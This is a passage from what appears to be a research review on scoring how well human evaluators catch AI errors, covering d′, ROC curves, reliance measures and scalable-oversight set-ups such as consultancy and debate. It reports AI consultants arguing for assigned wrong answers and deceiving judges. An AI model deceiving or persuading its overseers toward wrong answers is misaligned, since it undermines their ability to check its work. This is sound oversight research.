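When evaluators give a graded rating, such as a probability, researchers can see what would happen at several thresholds. For example, an evaluator could rate each of the 200 answers on a four-point scale.

| Rating | Wrong answers (40) | Right answers (160) |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly wrong | 12 | 3 |
| Probably wrong | 12 | 13 |
| Probably right | 12 | 48 |
| Clearly right | 4 | 96 |

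Rejecting only the answers rated "clearly wrong" would catch 30% of errors and reject 2% of right answers. Also rejecting those rated "probably wrong" would give B's rates of 60% and 10%, and rejecting everything not rated "clearly right" would give D's rates of 90% and 40%. The same ratings can therefore yield very different catch rates, depending on the threshold for rejection. The difference between the catch rate and the false rejection rate also depends on the threshold. It is 28 percentage points when only "clearly wrong" answers are rejected and 50 at the other two thresholds.

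A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the catch rate against the false rejection rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve measures discrimination independently of the threshold the evaluator uses. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a worse rating than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. An area of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an area of 1 means every wrong answer has a worse rating than every right one.

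Joining the points from the four-point scale with straight lines gives an area of 0.83. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that this method usually gives too low a figure, because a real curve bulges above the lines. If the impressions follow two normal curves of equal width, researchers can calculate the area from d′:

area = Φ(d′ ÷ √2)

Φ, the inverse of z, turns a position on the normal curve back into a share. For B and D, the area is 0.86.

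The area under the ROC curve includes thresholds that nobody would use, such as one that rejects 80% of right answers. An organisation deciding whether to rely on its evaluators also needs their catch rate and false rejection rate at the threshold they will apply.

### Extreme rates and unequal spread

The formula for d′ gives no finite value when an evaluator catches every error or none, because z(100%) and z(0%) are infinite. This often happens when a study has few wrong cases. A common remedy, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of outputs, separately for wrong and right outputs. An evaluator who catches all five errors and rejects four of 20 right answers has adjusted rates of 5.5/6 and 4.5/21, and a d′ of 2.2.

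Corrected values still depend heavily on the number of cases. If the evaluator had caught 50 of 50 errors and rejected 40 of 200 right answers, the raw rates would be the same but d′ would be 3.2. The correction can also make an evaluator with no skill appear to have some. Evaluator A, who accepts all 200 answers, would get a d′ of 0.49 because there are fewer wrong answers than right ones, so the added half raises the rejection rate more for wrong answers. Stanislaw and Todorov note that most researchers set d′ to zero when both rates are 0.

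The two curves may also differ in width. Wrong AI answers could easily vary more than right ones, since some errors are glaring and others show no visible sign. Suppose the right-output curve has a standard deviation of 1, and the wrong-output curve has a standard deviation of 1.5 and a peak 1.5 units further along. With a strict threshold for rejecting an answer, the evaluator catches 56% of errors and rejects 10% of right answers, for a d′ of 1.43. With a lenient threshold, the same evaluator catches 80% and rejects 40%, and d′ falls to 1.08. A researcher who had only the verdicts would mistake this change of threshold for a loss of ability.

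Yes-or-no verdicts at a single threshold cannot reveal the problem, but ratings can. Researchers convert the rates at each threshold with z and plot them against each other. The points should fall on a straight line whose slope is the width of the right-output curve divided by that of the wrong-output curve. A slope well below 1 means that wrong outputs vary more. The area is then

area = Φ(intercept ÷ √(1 + slope²))

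which stays the same wherever the evaluator sets the threshold. This is a good reason to collect ratings even in a study that is mainly about accepting and rejecting.

### Discrimination and calibrated confidence

Stated probabilities can be well calibrated yet useless for finding errors. If an AI is right 80% of the time, an evaluator who says 80% for every answer is perfectly calibrated but has an ROC area of 0.5. An evaluator who says 90% for every right answer and 60% for every wrong one has an ROC area of 1 but is badly calibrated, because none of the answers rated 60% is right.

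Poor calibration is often easier to correct than a failure to detect errors, because an organisation can choose a cut-off that suits the evaluator's habits. If an evaluator rates every answer 80%, no relabelling of the ratings will separate the right answers from the wrong ones. The area under the ROC curve depends only on the order of the ratings, so it can distinguish an evaluator who detects errors from one who does not, but it does not measure whether the stated probabilities are accurate.

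The average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth reflects both qualities. It is 0.16 for the person who always says 80% and 0.08 for the one who says 90% or 60%. If a study reports only this score, readers can't tell whether a poor result comes from poor discrimination or from misused numbers.

Researchers can also ask whether evaluators know which of their own verdicts to trust. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) describes a second type of ROC curve that measures this. It plots the share of correct responses given with high confidence against the share of incorrect responses given with high confidence, for each possible definition of "high". An evaluator who misses many errors but does well on this curve could still be useful, since they could pass the cases they are unsure about to a colleague.

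### Experts checking an AI's scores for teaching videos

An experiment with an AI that grades teaching videos shows how far ratings, verdicts and actions can differ. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to score 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Participants then saw the AI's score and reasons for each quality, rated their agreement with the AI from 1 to 5, and could revise their own score. In the instructions, the researchers warned participants that the AI could be wrong but did not disclose that they had altered some of its scores by at least two points.

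The analysis compared 26 of these planted errors with 80 scores that were within a point of the answer key. The average agreement rating was 2.73 for the planted errors and 3.85 for the correct scores, and the area under the ROC curve was 0.77. When Dong and colleagues counted a rating of 1 or 2 as a rejection, the experts caught 44% of the errors and rejected 10% of the correct scores. Those rates give a d′ of about 1.13, which implies an area of 0.79 if the underlying distributions for errors and correct scores are equally wide, close to the observed 0.77. The experts could therefore tell the errors from the correct scores moderately well, and the low catch rate is partly due to the cut-off. Counting a neutral rating of 3 as a rejection could only have raised the catch rate, but it would also have led to more false rejections.

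The experts seldom revised their own scores, doing so in 21% of judgements where the AI's score was a planted error and in 17% where it was correct. An expert who has already given a sound score has no reason to change it on seeing a wrong one, so these similar rates do not show that the experts could not tell wrong scores from correct ones. Of the revised scores on planted errors, 17% moved towards the AI's false score and away from the answer key.

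The area of 0.77 may be too high for errors in general. Dong and colleagues kept only planted errors that someone could verify from the video, and left out six cases in which the AI's own score was two or more points off. The experts caught 29% of the errors when the score was off by two points and 55% when it was off by four. They had also scored every video beforehand, so they could notice a planted error by comparing the score they were shown with their own. That comparison would not help them catch a mistake about something they did not know. When one video placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of the cell cycle, all 12 experts initially accepted the explanation as essentially correct, but the AI flagged the mistake.

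The answer key has weaknesses too. One researcher decided the final reference scores after reading the AI's comments, and the experts often disagreed with one another. But the area hardly changed when the analysis used four other ways of setting the key, including averages of the experts' unaided scores.

After the experts saw the AI's scores, their own scores for the unaltered items also moved closer to the key, from an average of 0.87 points away to 0.73. Nobody rescored the videos without the AI, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

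### Combining independent judgements

If people have trouble telling good advice from bad, an organisation could use a procedure that doesn't require them to. Berger and colleagues tested one in which a person and an AI answer independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen either answer, breaks the tie. The researchers used existing data rather than running a new experiment. From ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people, they calculated how the procedure would have performed with every possible pair of unaided people.

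In all ten datasets, the procedure was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. The gain ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and was about 4.5 points overall. The procedure required a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

The difference comes from how each approach settles disagreements:

| When the person and the AI disagree | People given advice | Independent tiebreakers |
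|---|---|---|
| Sided with the AI when it was right | 34% | 71% |
| Rejected the AI's answer when it was wrong | 80% | 47% |
| d′ calculated from these averages | 0.43 | 0.48 |

Berger and colleagues conclude that people given advice do not discriminate well enough and also follow the AI too rarely. The averages suggest that the main problem is following the AI too rarely. The tiebreakers' d′ is barely higher, but they side with the AI much more often, which helps because the AI was right in 21 of every 34 disagreements. On average, tiebreakers settle about 62% of disagreements correctly, compared with 52% for people given advice. Always siding with the AI would also settle 62% correctly. Averages over such different tasks can hide large differences between them, though, and in the datasets where people given advice already beat the AI alone, the independent procedure did better still.

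Some of the reluctance to follow advice may be due to the design of the original studies, because in most of the datasets people answered before seeing the AI's answer.

Berger and colleagues built a signal detection model to explain the differences between tasks. It predicts a group's accuracy from the group's d′ and criterion and from the accuracy of the people and the AI on their own. The model correctly predicted which approach would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons. On hotel reviews, where unaided people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, people could have matched the independent procedure just by following more advice. On book reviews, where people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, their criterion was already close to neutral, and they could have matched the procedure only with much better discrimination. Showing the AI's reasons did not consistently improve either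 d′ or the criterion.

The model assumes that people and the AI make mistakes independently. If they did, a tiebreaker would reject wrong AI answers as often as they side with right ones, because both happen whenever the tiebreaker is right. In fact, tiebreakers rejected 47% of wrong AI answers and sided with 71% of right ones, which suggests that people tend to make mistakes on the same cases as the AI.

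The procedure is a poor choice where the main aim is to catch the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, the final answer was right about 12 percentage points less often than with advice, and about 17 points less often than when people worked alone. To overturn a wrong answer, the first person has to disagree with it, and then the second person has to disagree as well. The overall gain in accuracy came entirely from cases where the AI was right.

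## Measuring losses against the best possible use of the advice

RAIR, RSR and the error catch rate all score a decision by whether the AI turned out to be right. If an evaluator follows an AI because all the available evidence favours its answer, and the answer is wrong, the decision is scored as a failure, although anyone with the same information should have made the same choice. Guo et al. (2024) object to this in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and uses it perfectly, and count only the shortfall as the person's loss. They credit Fok and Weld with the names for the two approaches, "outcome-graded" and "strategy-graded" reliance.

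Outcome grading can also support opposite diagnoses of the same result. In the earlier example of 100 two-option questions, the AI is right on 80, the person working alone is right on 60, and the person is right on 78 after seeing the AI's answers. The person would have scored higher by following the AI every time, which suggests under-reliance. But 16 of the person's 22 wrong final answers match a wrong answer from the AI, and only six come from rejecting a right one, which suggests over-reliance. Guo et al. point to several published experiments with this contradiction.

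Most researchers still judge reliance by outcome. Von Felten and colleagues, for example, count it as over-reliance whenever someone abandons a correct first answer because of wrong advice. Whether such behaviour can fairly be called a bias depends on what participants knew. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) examined 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that claimed to find biased behaviour. Only ten gave participants, in at least one condition, enough information for a rational person to identify the best decision.

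### The definitions step by step

The framework treats each final decision as a choice between the person's own answer and the AI's. The reliance level is the share of disagreements in which the person chooses the AI's answer. This is the switch fraction, which is 75% in the example.

An ideal decision-maker's choices depend on what distinguishes one disagreement from another. Suppose a visible cue, such as a low confidence score beside the AI's answer, appears in 12 of the 40 disagreements.

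| Disagreements | AI right | Person right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 with the cue | 4 | 8 | Own answer |
| 28 without the cue | 26 | 2 | AI's answer |

The rational baseline is the best score a person could get by either always following the AI or never following it. Always following it gives 80 right answers and never following it gives 60, so the baseline is 80. On a task where people are more accurate than the AI, the baseline would be their unaided score.

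The rational benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker, who makes the better choice in each row. The ideal decision-maker gets eight right among the marked disagreements, 26 among the others, and the 50 that the person in the example and the AI both had right from the start, for a total of 84. The ideal decision-maker sides with the AI in 28 of the 40 disagreements, so the appropriate reliance level is 70%. The person in the example sides with the AI in 75% of them, which is slight over-reliance.

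The gap between baseline and benchmark, here four points, is the most that combining the two sources can add. It does not have to grow when the AI improves. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly distinguishes the value of an AI's advice alone from its joint value with what the person already knows, and argues that the joint value is usually what matters for AI assistance.

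To separate the two kinds of loss, Guo et al. work out the best possible score at the person's own reliance level. An ideal decision-maker who had to side with the AI 30 times would do so in all 28 unmarked disagreements and in two marked ones. On average, this yields 26 right answers from the unmarked disagreements, 0.7 from the two marked ones and 6.7 from the ten in which the decision-maker keeps their own answer. With the 50 shared right answers, the total is 83.3. Both losses are then measured in units of the four-point possible gain:

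reliance loss = (84 − 83.3) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.17

discrimination loss = (83.3 − 78) ÷ 4 ≈ 1.33

The person followed the AI about as often as they should have, but in the wrong cases. For instance, they may have followed it in six of the 12 marked disagreements and rejected it in four of the 28 others. Advice to trust the AI a little less would recover less than one of the six lost answers, and learning to use the cue could recover the rest.

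The framework also accounts for how much each bad choice loses on average. Following the AI in a marked disagreement loses a third of a correct answer, because the person is right eight times out of 12 and the AI four. Rejecting the AI in an unmarked disagreement loses 0.86 of a correct answer. If the person and the AI were equally likely to be right, neither choice would lose anything on average, but outcome grading would still count half of the choices as mistakes.

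Even the ideal decision-maker gets imperfect scores when graded by outcome. Following the cue gives a RAIR of 0.87, an RSR of 0.80 and, on the disagreements, a d′ of 1.95, compared with 0.59 for the person. A researcher who judged people against perfect scores would blame them for errors that the cue could not have revealed.

### Three earlier experiments

Guo et al. applied the framework to data from three experiments. In Lai and Tan's study of hotel reviews, where unaided people did little better than chance, the AI alone did better than every group that received its advice. It also did better than ideal decision-makers would have done if they had followed the AI only as often as those groups did. People therefore followed the AI too rarely to match its performance, however well they chose when to follow it. But the benchmark was only slightly above the baseline. Guo et al. conclude that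 the experiment was poorly suited to testing whether people and AI can do better together, because people had so little to add.

The reanalysis also compared ways of presenting the advice. Telling people the AI's accuracy led to about the same reliance loss as highlighting influential words, but a smaller discrimination loss. Guo et al. suggest that the accuracy figure helped people recognise when the AI was more likely than they were to be right. This is a little puzzling, since the figure was the same for every review. The figure may have led people to overrule the AI only when they felt sure.

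In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave people a better chance of improving on the AI's answers by choosing questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people were. They paid participants for each right answer. In judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, unaided people scored 82%, the AI 84%, and people who saw the AI's answers and confidence 89%. On 20 logic questions from a law-school admission test, the AI scored 65% and people in a pilot study 67%. Seeing the AI's answers and confidence raised accuracy on these questions by 20.1% relative to unaided participants. On book reviews the gain was only 2.2%, partly because there were few reviews that the AI got right and people found hard.

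People did not do significantly better when they saw explanations than when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer tended to help people when the AI was right and mislead them when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues saw this as a sign of over-reliance.

Guo et al. reanalysed the logic questions and reached a different conclusion. People followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this accounted for very little of their loss, most of which was discrimination loss. All the assisted groups beat the baseline but achieved only a small part of the possible gain. If this is right, a general warning not to trust the AI too much would hardly help. Guo et al. recommend explanations that show when the AI tends to fail.

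In the third experiment, a 2021 study by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, some people predicted rearrests before seeing the AI's prediction and others saw it immediately. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. Guo et al. found that people who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first may therefore have brought the amount people relied on the AI closer to the ideal without helping them choose when to rely on it.

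Guo et al. also report that participants did better when they gave probabilities than when they gave yes-or-no predictions. Some of this difference comes from the scoring. Both kinds of answer earned 1 minus the squared distance from the truth, so someone who always said 50% would score 0.75, while someone who guessed yes or no at random would average 0.5. Comparing each format with its own baseline is safer. By that standard, people still did better with probabilities, since only in that format did AI advice raise their scores above those of unaided people.

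### How reliance and decision quality come apart

The framework requires people's own answers as well as the AI's. Schoeffer and colleagues use only three figures: the AI's accuracy, the share of its answers that people accept, and the accuracy of the final decisions. For yes-or-no decisions, these are enough to work out how many of the AI's right and wrong answers people accepted.

They imagine two ways of presenting an AI's advice, each of which raises final accuracy from 50% to 60%. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, the two could work like this:

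| | Before | Design 1 | Design 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice accepted | 50% | 30% | 90% |
| Final accuracy | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Error catch rate | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| False rejection rate | 50% | 57% | 14% |

People using Design 1 catch every error and those using Design 2 catch none, although their final accuracy is the same.

Schoeffer and colleagues also work out when people can beat the AI. If an AI is right 90% of the time, only 10% of its answers are wrong, so anyone who rejects more than 20% must reject more right answers than wrong ones. In general, people can beat the AI only if their acceptance rate is above twice its accuracy minus 100%. There is no similar upper limit below 100%, because a person who rejects only one answer beats the AI if that answer is wrong.

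A team can also narrowly beat the AI in a small study by luck, even if the person has no ability to detect errors. If an AI is right on seven of ten questions and a person accepts seven of its answers at random, the person has an 18.3% chance of beating it. If the AI is right on 60 of 100 questions and the person accepts 95 answers at random, the chance is 31.4%.

Schoeffer and colleagues define over-reliance as accepting more of the AI's answers than are right, which conflicts with Guo et al.'s definition. On the 100 questions, the ideal decision-maker accepts the AI's answer on the 60 where the person and the AI agree and on the 28 unmarked disagreements, 88 in total. The AI is right on only 80, so Schoeffer and colleagues' definition would count the ideal decision-maker as over-relying.

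They also propose a score for the quality of reliance, Q. At a given acceptance rate, Q is 0 for the lowest possible final accuracy and 1 for the highest. They say that Q can be compared across studies because the AI's accuracy does not influence it. However, when people accept more answers than are right, Q equals the share of their rejections that were justified, so someone who rejected answers at random would have a Q equal to the AI's error rate.

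That affects how to interpret the Q scores in their reanalyses, which don't show on their own whether participants did better than chance. In a 2021 experiment by Liu, Lai and Tan, participants did slightly worse than chance, with a Q of 0.29 with one kind of explanation and 0.22 with another, when random rejection would have given 0.33. In a 2024 experiment by Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, participants without explanations did somewhat better than chance, with a Q of 0.53 against 0.43 for random rejection.

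### How often people and AI together beat both

The results of Bansal and colleagues are unusual. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reported differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (g = −0.23, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

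People working with the AI did better than either alone when people were the better of the two (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). The table shows examples that Bansal and colleagues and Vaccaro and colleagues give from single experiments.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Judging beer reviews | 82% | 84% | 89% |
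| Predicting income category | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

The bird and hotel review tasks come from one study by Cabrera and colleagues, which used the same interface and AI accuracy for both. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. This is plausible, but people who are better at a task also have more correct answers to contribute, even if they are no better at choosing between their own answer and the AI's.

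These experiments compare combinations with the rational baseline. This comparison cannot show whether a combination failed because people misused the advice or because there was little to gain, as in Lai and Tan's experiment. The baseline is also slightly too hard to beat, because researchers choose the better performer after seeing the results, and chance tends to inflate the higher score.

The experiments in the 2024 review mostly used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents search for and analyse experiments that used generative AI, and their October 2026 run covered 420 papers. As in the 2024 review, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two, the people or the AI, did better alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons measured how the AI performed alone, so more than 90% of them cannot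 be used to tell whether the person added anything. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, which they describe as a sanity check.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) offer a more optimistic reading in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They went back to the 74 papers in the 2024 review and found that only ten included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case. When people had explanations but no such feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (g = 0.30), though the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Bansal and colleagues' participants had feedback after every review.

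None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so something else about them could explain the difference. Feedback also requires an answer key soon after each decision. The result still fits Guo et al.'s emphasis on discrimination, because people can hardly learn which cues predict an AI's errors if they never find out when it was wrong.

### What the ideal decision-maker is assumed to know

All the losses in Guo et al.'s framework depend on what researchers assume people could have noticed. The table shows the losses, counted in right answers, under three such assumptions for the person who scored 78 on the 100 questions.

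| Information available | Benchmark | Appropriate reliance level | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing distinguishes the disagreements | 80 | 100% | 5.0 | −3.0 |
| The cue marks 12 of them | 84 | 70% | 0.7 | 5.3 |
| Details reveal who is right each time | 90 | 75% | 0 | 12.0 |

At a reliance level of 75%, the person relies too little under the first assumption, too much under the second and the right amount under the third. The negative loss in the top row means the person did better than the assumption allows, either by luck or by noticing something the researchers left out.

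Researchers can count how often the AI is right when a confidence score is low. They cannot do this for long texts or computer programs, because no two are alike. Guo et al. handle such cases with two estimates. The upper estimate, shown in the bottom row of the table, treats every case as unique, so the ideal decision-maker in effect knows who was right. This brings back the hindsight that the framework was meant to remove. For the lower estimate, a clustering program groups similar cases, and the ideal decision-maker knows only how often each source is right in each group.

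Guo et al. based their main results on the upper estimate and then repeated the analysis with the lower one. Discrimination loss was still the main problem on the logic questions, which makes that finding more convincing. The rearrest result is less secure because, in the main analysis, reliance loss was lower for people who answered first, but the appendix describes an improvement for those who saw the AI's prediction immediately.

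Grouping similar cases works best when errors are associated with features that many cases share. A program with one missing security check looks almost identical to the correct version, so both would probably end up in the same group. The benchmark would then treat the flaw as undetectable, although a careful programmer could find it. What a programmer can find also depends on effort. Running the program may expose an error that reading it does not, so researchers have to decide whether a programmer's failure to run it counts as a loss.

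A less ambitious approach is to test particular cues. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measures how much a given piece of information could improve the decisions people already make. If a confidence score could have improved those decisions considerably, people were not making full use of it. This method does not require a list of everything people could have seen, but it can only test cues that researchers have thought of.

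The framework also limits people to choosing between their own first answer and the AI's, so, like RAIR and RSR, it leaves out shared mistakes. A person who corrected seven of the ten shared mistakes would score 85, above the supposed maximum of 84. Guo et al. acknowledge that a choice between two answers does not suit every task, particularly when people can choose something in between.

Someone responsible for safety may also care little about whether an error was foreseeable, because a faulty program does the same damage either way. On the 100 questions, the ideal decision-maker rejects only eight of the AI's 20 wrong answers, an error catch rate of 40%. An organisation deciding whether its checks are good enough needs to know that rate, even if the evaluator's reasoning is faultless.

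The benchmark is more useful for deciding how to improve the checks. The person in the example rejected four of the 20 wrong answers, and using the cue better would have raised that to eight. Catching the other 12 would take information the cue does not provide, such as a second opinion or a test of the AI's answer.

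## Applying the measures when evaluators cannot solve the task

Most of the measures so far come from experiments in which people could attempt the task themselves, such as judging whether a hotel review is genuine. But evaluators in scalable oversight often cannot do the work they check. Several assumptions behind the measures then fail, and a score can look good against one baseline but poor against another.

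### Sandwiching, consultancy and debate

To score evaluators who cannot solve the task, researchers need an answer key from another source. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching, a method for tasks where the AI is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts do the task with the AI's help, and the experts supply the answer key. If the non-experts come close to the experts' standard, their way of working with the AI is promising. Bowman and colleagues tried the method in 2022.

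Many later studies use existing exam answers as the key and create the gap in knowledge by hiding something from the evaluator. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, asked people about science-fiction stories they had not read. Experts who had the full text argued with them and could show them verified quotations. The evaluator, whom these studies call the judge, then chose between two answers. Researchers use three main set-ups:

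- In assigned consultancy, researchers tell a single expert or AI which answer to argue for, and half the time it is the wrong one. The judge asks questions and then decides.
- In open consultancy, the AI argues for the answer it favours itself.
- In debate, two experts or AIs argue for opposite answers. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, in the hope that lying would be harder than refuting a lie.

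Open consultancy is the closest to how people ordinarily use AI models. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats people as judges in a consultancy whenever they are deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

Sandwiching suggests its own measure, the share of the gap between non-experts and experts that the AI's help closes:

gap recovered = (assisted accuracy − unaided accuracy) ÷ (expert accuracy − unaided accuracy)

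In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used this formula for AI judges. Their human judges answered questions about stories they had not read, and were right 60% of the time without help and 88% after a debate. People who had read the stories scored 89% on a broader set of questions, which Khan and colleagues regard as a lower bound for experts. Debate closed 97% of the gap between unaided judges and experts if expert accuracy is 89%, but 70% if it is 100%, so the result depends on the estimate of expert accuracy.

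### When the first answer is a guess

RAIR and RSR sort cases by whether the person's first answer was right. That makes sense if the answer reflects something the person knows. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55% at the start of 91% of debates. The first answer of someone that unsure is close to a guess, so RSR measures how often they stuck with a guess that happened to be right.

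Suppose an evaluator guesses on two-option questions and then ignores the AI. RSR is 100%, because the evaluator keeps every lucky guess. But the guesses match half of the AI's answers, right or wrong, so the error catch rate and the false rejection rate are both 50%. An evaluator who keeps the guess in 70% of disagreements, regardless of whether the AI is right, has an RSR of 70% and rejects 35% of both right and wrong answers.

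If the evaluator instead forgets the guess and judges the AI's answer on its merits, RSR equals the error catch rate on average, but is less precise because it uses only about half of the AI's wrong answers. The catch rate is therefore the better measure in this case too.

An experiment on claims about COVID-19 shows how far the two can differ even when people know something about the subject. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims as true or false before and after talking to an AI. In the consultancy sessions, the AI argued for an assigned answer. These are the counts implied by the published percentages:

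| First answer | AI's answer | Sessions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 121 |
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 62 |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 69 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 17 |

RAIR is 75% (62 of 83) and RSR is 49% (69 of 140). The error catch rate is 37%, since people rejected 86 of the 230 wrong answers, and the false rejection rate is 16% (35 of 218). RSR leaves out the 90 sessions in which people started with the same wrong belief that the AI was defending. They kept that belief in 73 of these sessions and dropped it in 17, which account for a fifth of all the errors they caught. Such shared mistakes matter more as evaluators know less, since someone who guesses between two answers will share about half of the AI's errors.

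### Rejecting work without being able to redo it

On open-ended work, evaluators may be unable to give a first answer. Someone who cannot write a program has nothing to submit before seeing the AI's version, so researchers cannot calculate RAIR, RSR or the switch fraction. They can still ask the evaluator whether the AI's answer is correct. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker AI models judge the code and puzzle solutions of stronger ones. One judge could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles alone, while the model it judged solved 62.5%. The judge only had to label each solution correct or incorrect, so the researchers could score its judgments on every puzzle.

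Elasky and colleagues scored judges separately on right and wrong solutions because a judge who gives the same verdict by default can score well on plain accuracy. In three of five model pairings, adding an AI critic reduced the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, with little change in the share of right solutions they rejected.

When a question has only two options, rejecting one means choosing the other, so researchers can't distinguish rejecting an answer from knowing the right one. With a proof, an evaluator can correctly say that a step fails without knowing whether the theorem is true. Researchers should therefore score the evaluator's judgment of the AI's work separately from any correction the evaluator offers.

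A correct rejection also reveals little about why the evaluator rejected the answer. Recchia and colleagues read 72 conversations in which people answered correctly although the AI's own answer had been wrong, and only 40 involved successful probing. Judges may also reject an answer because they notice that the AI is bluffing. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges caught the AI consultant, GPT-4, 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, but believed it only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 lied badly enough to reveal which side it was on. That clue disappears when an AI believes its own mistake. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) gives another reason to expect this, because it found that models argue more persuasively for positions they hold.

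The false rejection rate gives a rough idea of how many catches were luck. If evaluators see imaginary faults equally often in right and wrong answers, then

error catch rate = share truly detected + (1 − share truly detected) × false rejection rate

so that

share truly detected = (error catch rate − false rejection rate) ÷ (1 − false rejection rate)

For evaluator B, who catches 60% of errors and rejects 10% of right answers, this gives 56%. For the people who judged COVID-19 claims, whose catch rate was 37%, it gives 25%. Researchers can replace the assumption with a direct count by asking evaluators where the error is and why it is wrong. Experts then decide whether the evaluator found a real fault.

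Recording how the evaluator checked also helps. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* distinguishes the probability that a check lets a false claim through from the probability that a person carries out the check incorrectly. A programmer may miss a bug because none of the test inputs triggers it, or because they misread the output when one does. Better tests would help in the first case and more careful reading in the second, but a verdict of "correct" alone doesn't show which is needed.

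### Outputs that are partly wrong

Long outputs often mix correct and incorrect claims. If a report contains 20 claims and each has a 98% chance of being right, about a third of such reports contain at least one error. If evaluators give only a verdict on the whole report, researchers cannot tell an evaluator who found the serious mistake from one who objected to a correct sentence.

Researchers can ask evaluators to mark the claims they think are wrong. Suppose 50 of these reports contain 1,000 claims, 20 of them wrong, and an evaluator marks 30 claims, including 12 of the wrong ones. The error catch rate is 60% (12 of 20) and the false rejection rate is only 1.8% (18 of 980), but 18 of the 30 marks are mistaken. When right claims far outnumber wrong ones, studies should also report the share of marks that point to a real error, which is 40% here.

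Researchers also have to decide what counts as one error. A wrong sign early in a calculation may make every later line wrong, and an evaluator who marks only the last line has noticed a problem without finding its cause. If the error is an omission, evaluators have no text to mark. Researchers should settle these rules before they see the evaluators' responses, and should weight errors by severity if they could range from a misspelt name to a tenfold overdose. To calculate an ROC area, they need evaluators to rate either each whole output or every claim on a fixed list, because the calculation requires ratings of correct claims as well as wrong ones.

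### Two baselines for the same evaluator

In assigned consultancy, accepting every answer scores 50%, because researchers make the AI argue for the wrong answer half the time. If the AI chose its own answers and was right three times out of four, accepting every answer would score 75%. The evaluator's own score would also change, and the table gives the new score for three sets of consultancies, assuming that the error catch rate and the false rejection rate stay the same. The false rejection rate for human consultants is estimated from the overall accuracy of 74% in their consultancies and the 40% of dishonest consultancies in which they deceived the judge.

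| | Error catch rate | False rejection rate | Accuracy if AI right 50% | If right 75% | If right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, AI consultant | 37% | 16% | 61% | 72% | 79% |
| Michael and colleagues, human consultants | 60% | 12% | 74% | 81% | 85% |
| Michael and colleagues, AI consultant | 87% | 26% | 80% | 77% | 75% |
| Accepting everything | 0% | 0% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

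All three groups do better than they would by accepting every AI answer when the AI is right half the time, but none does when it is right 90% of the time. When it is right 75% of the time, the people judging COVID-19 claims would do better to accept every answer without checking. A study can therefore report a large improvement over assigned consultancy even though its evaluators would still do worse than the AI alone.

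The two rates would change, because the best threshold for rejecting an answer rises as errors become rarer. If the AI is right 90% of the time, judges with the same d′ as those in the third row could reach about 92%, just above the baseline, by using the best threshold. But the AI's natural mistakes may be harder to spot than its assigned ones.

Guo et al.'s rational baseline also reduces to the AI-alone baseline when evaluators can only guess, because never following the AI scores about 50% on two-option questions.

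### Debates with human judges

Early experiments by Parrish and colleagues in 2022 found no significant benefit from short debates about stories hidden from the judge. Four later studies compared debate with assigned consultancy:

| Study | Judges' accuracy without help | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues (2023), human experts | Close to guessing | 74% | 84% |
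| Khan and colleagues (2024) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues (2025) | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
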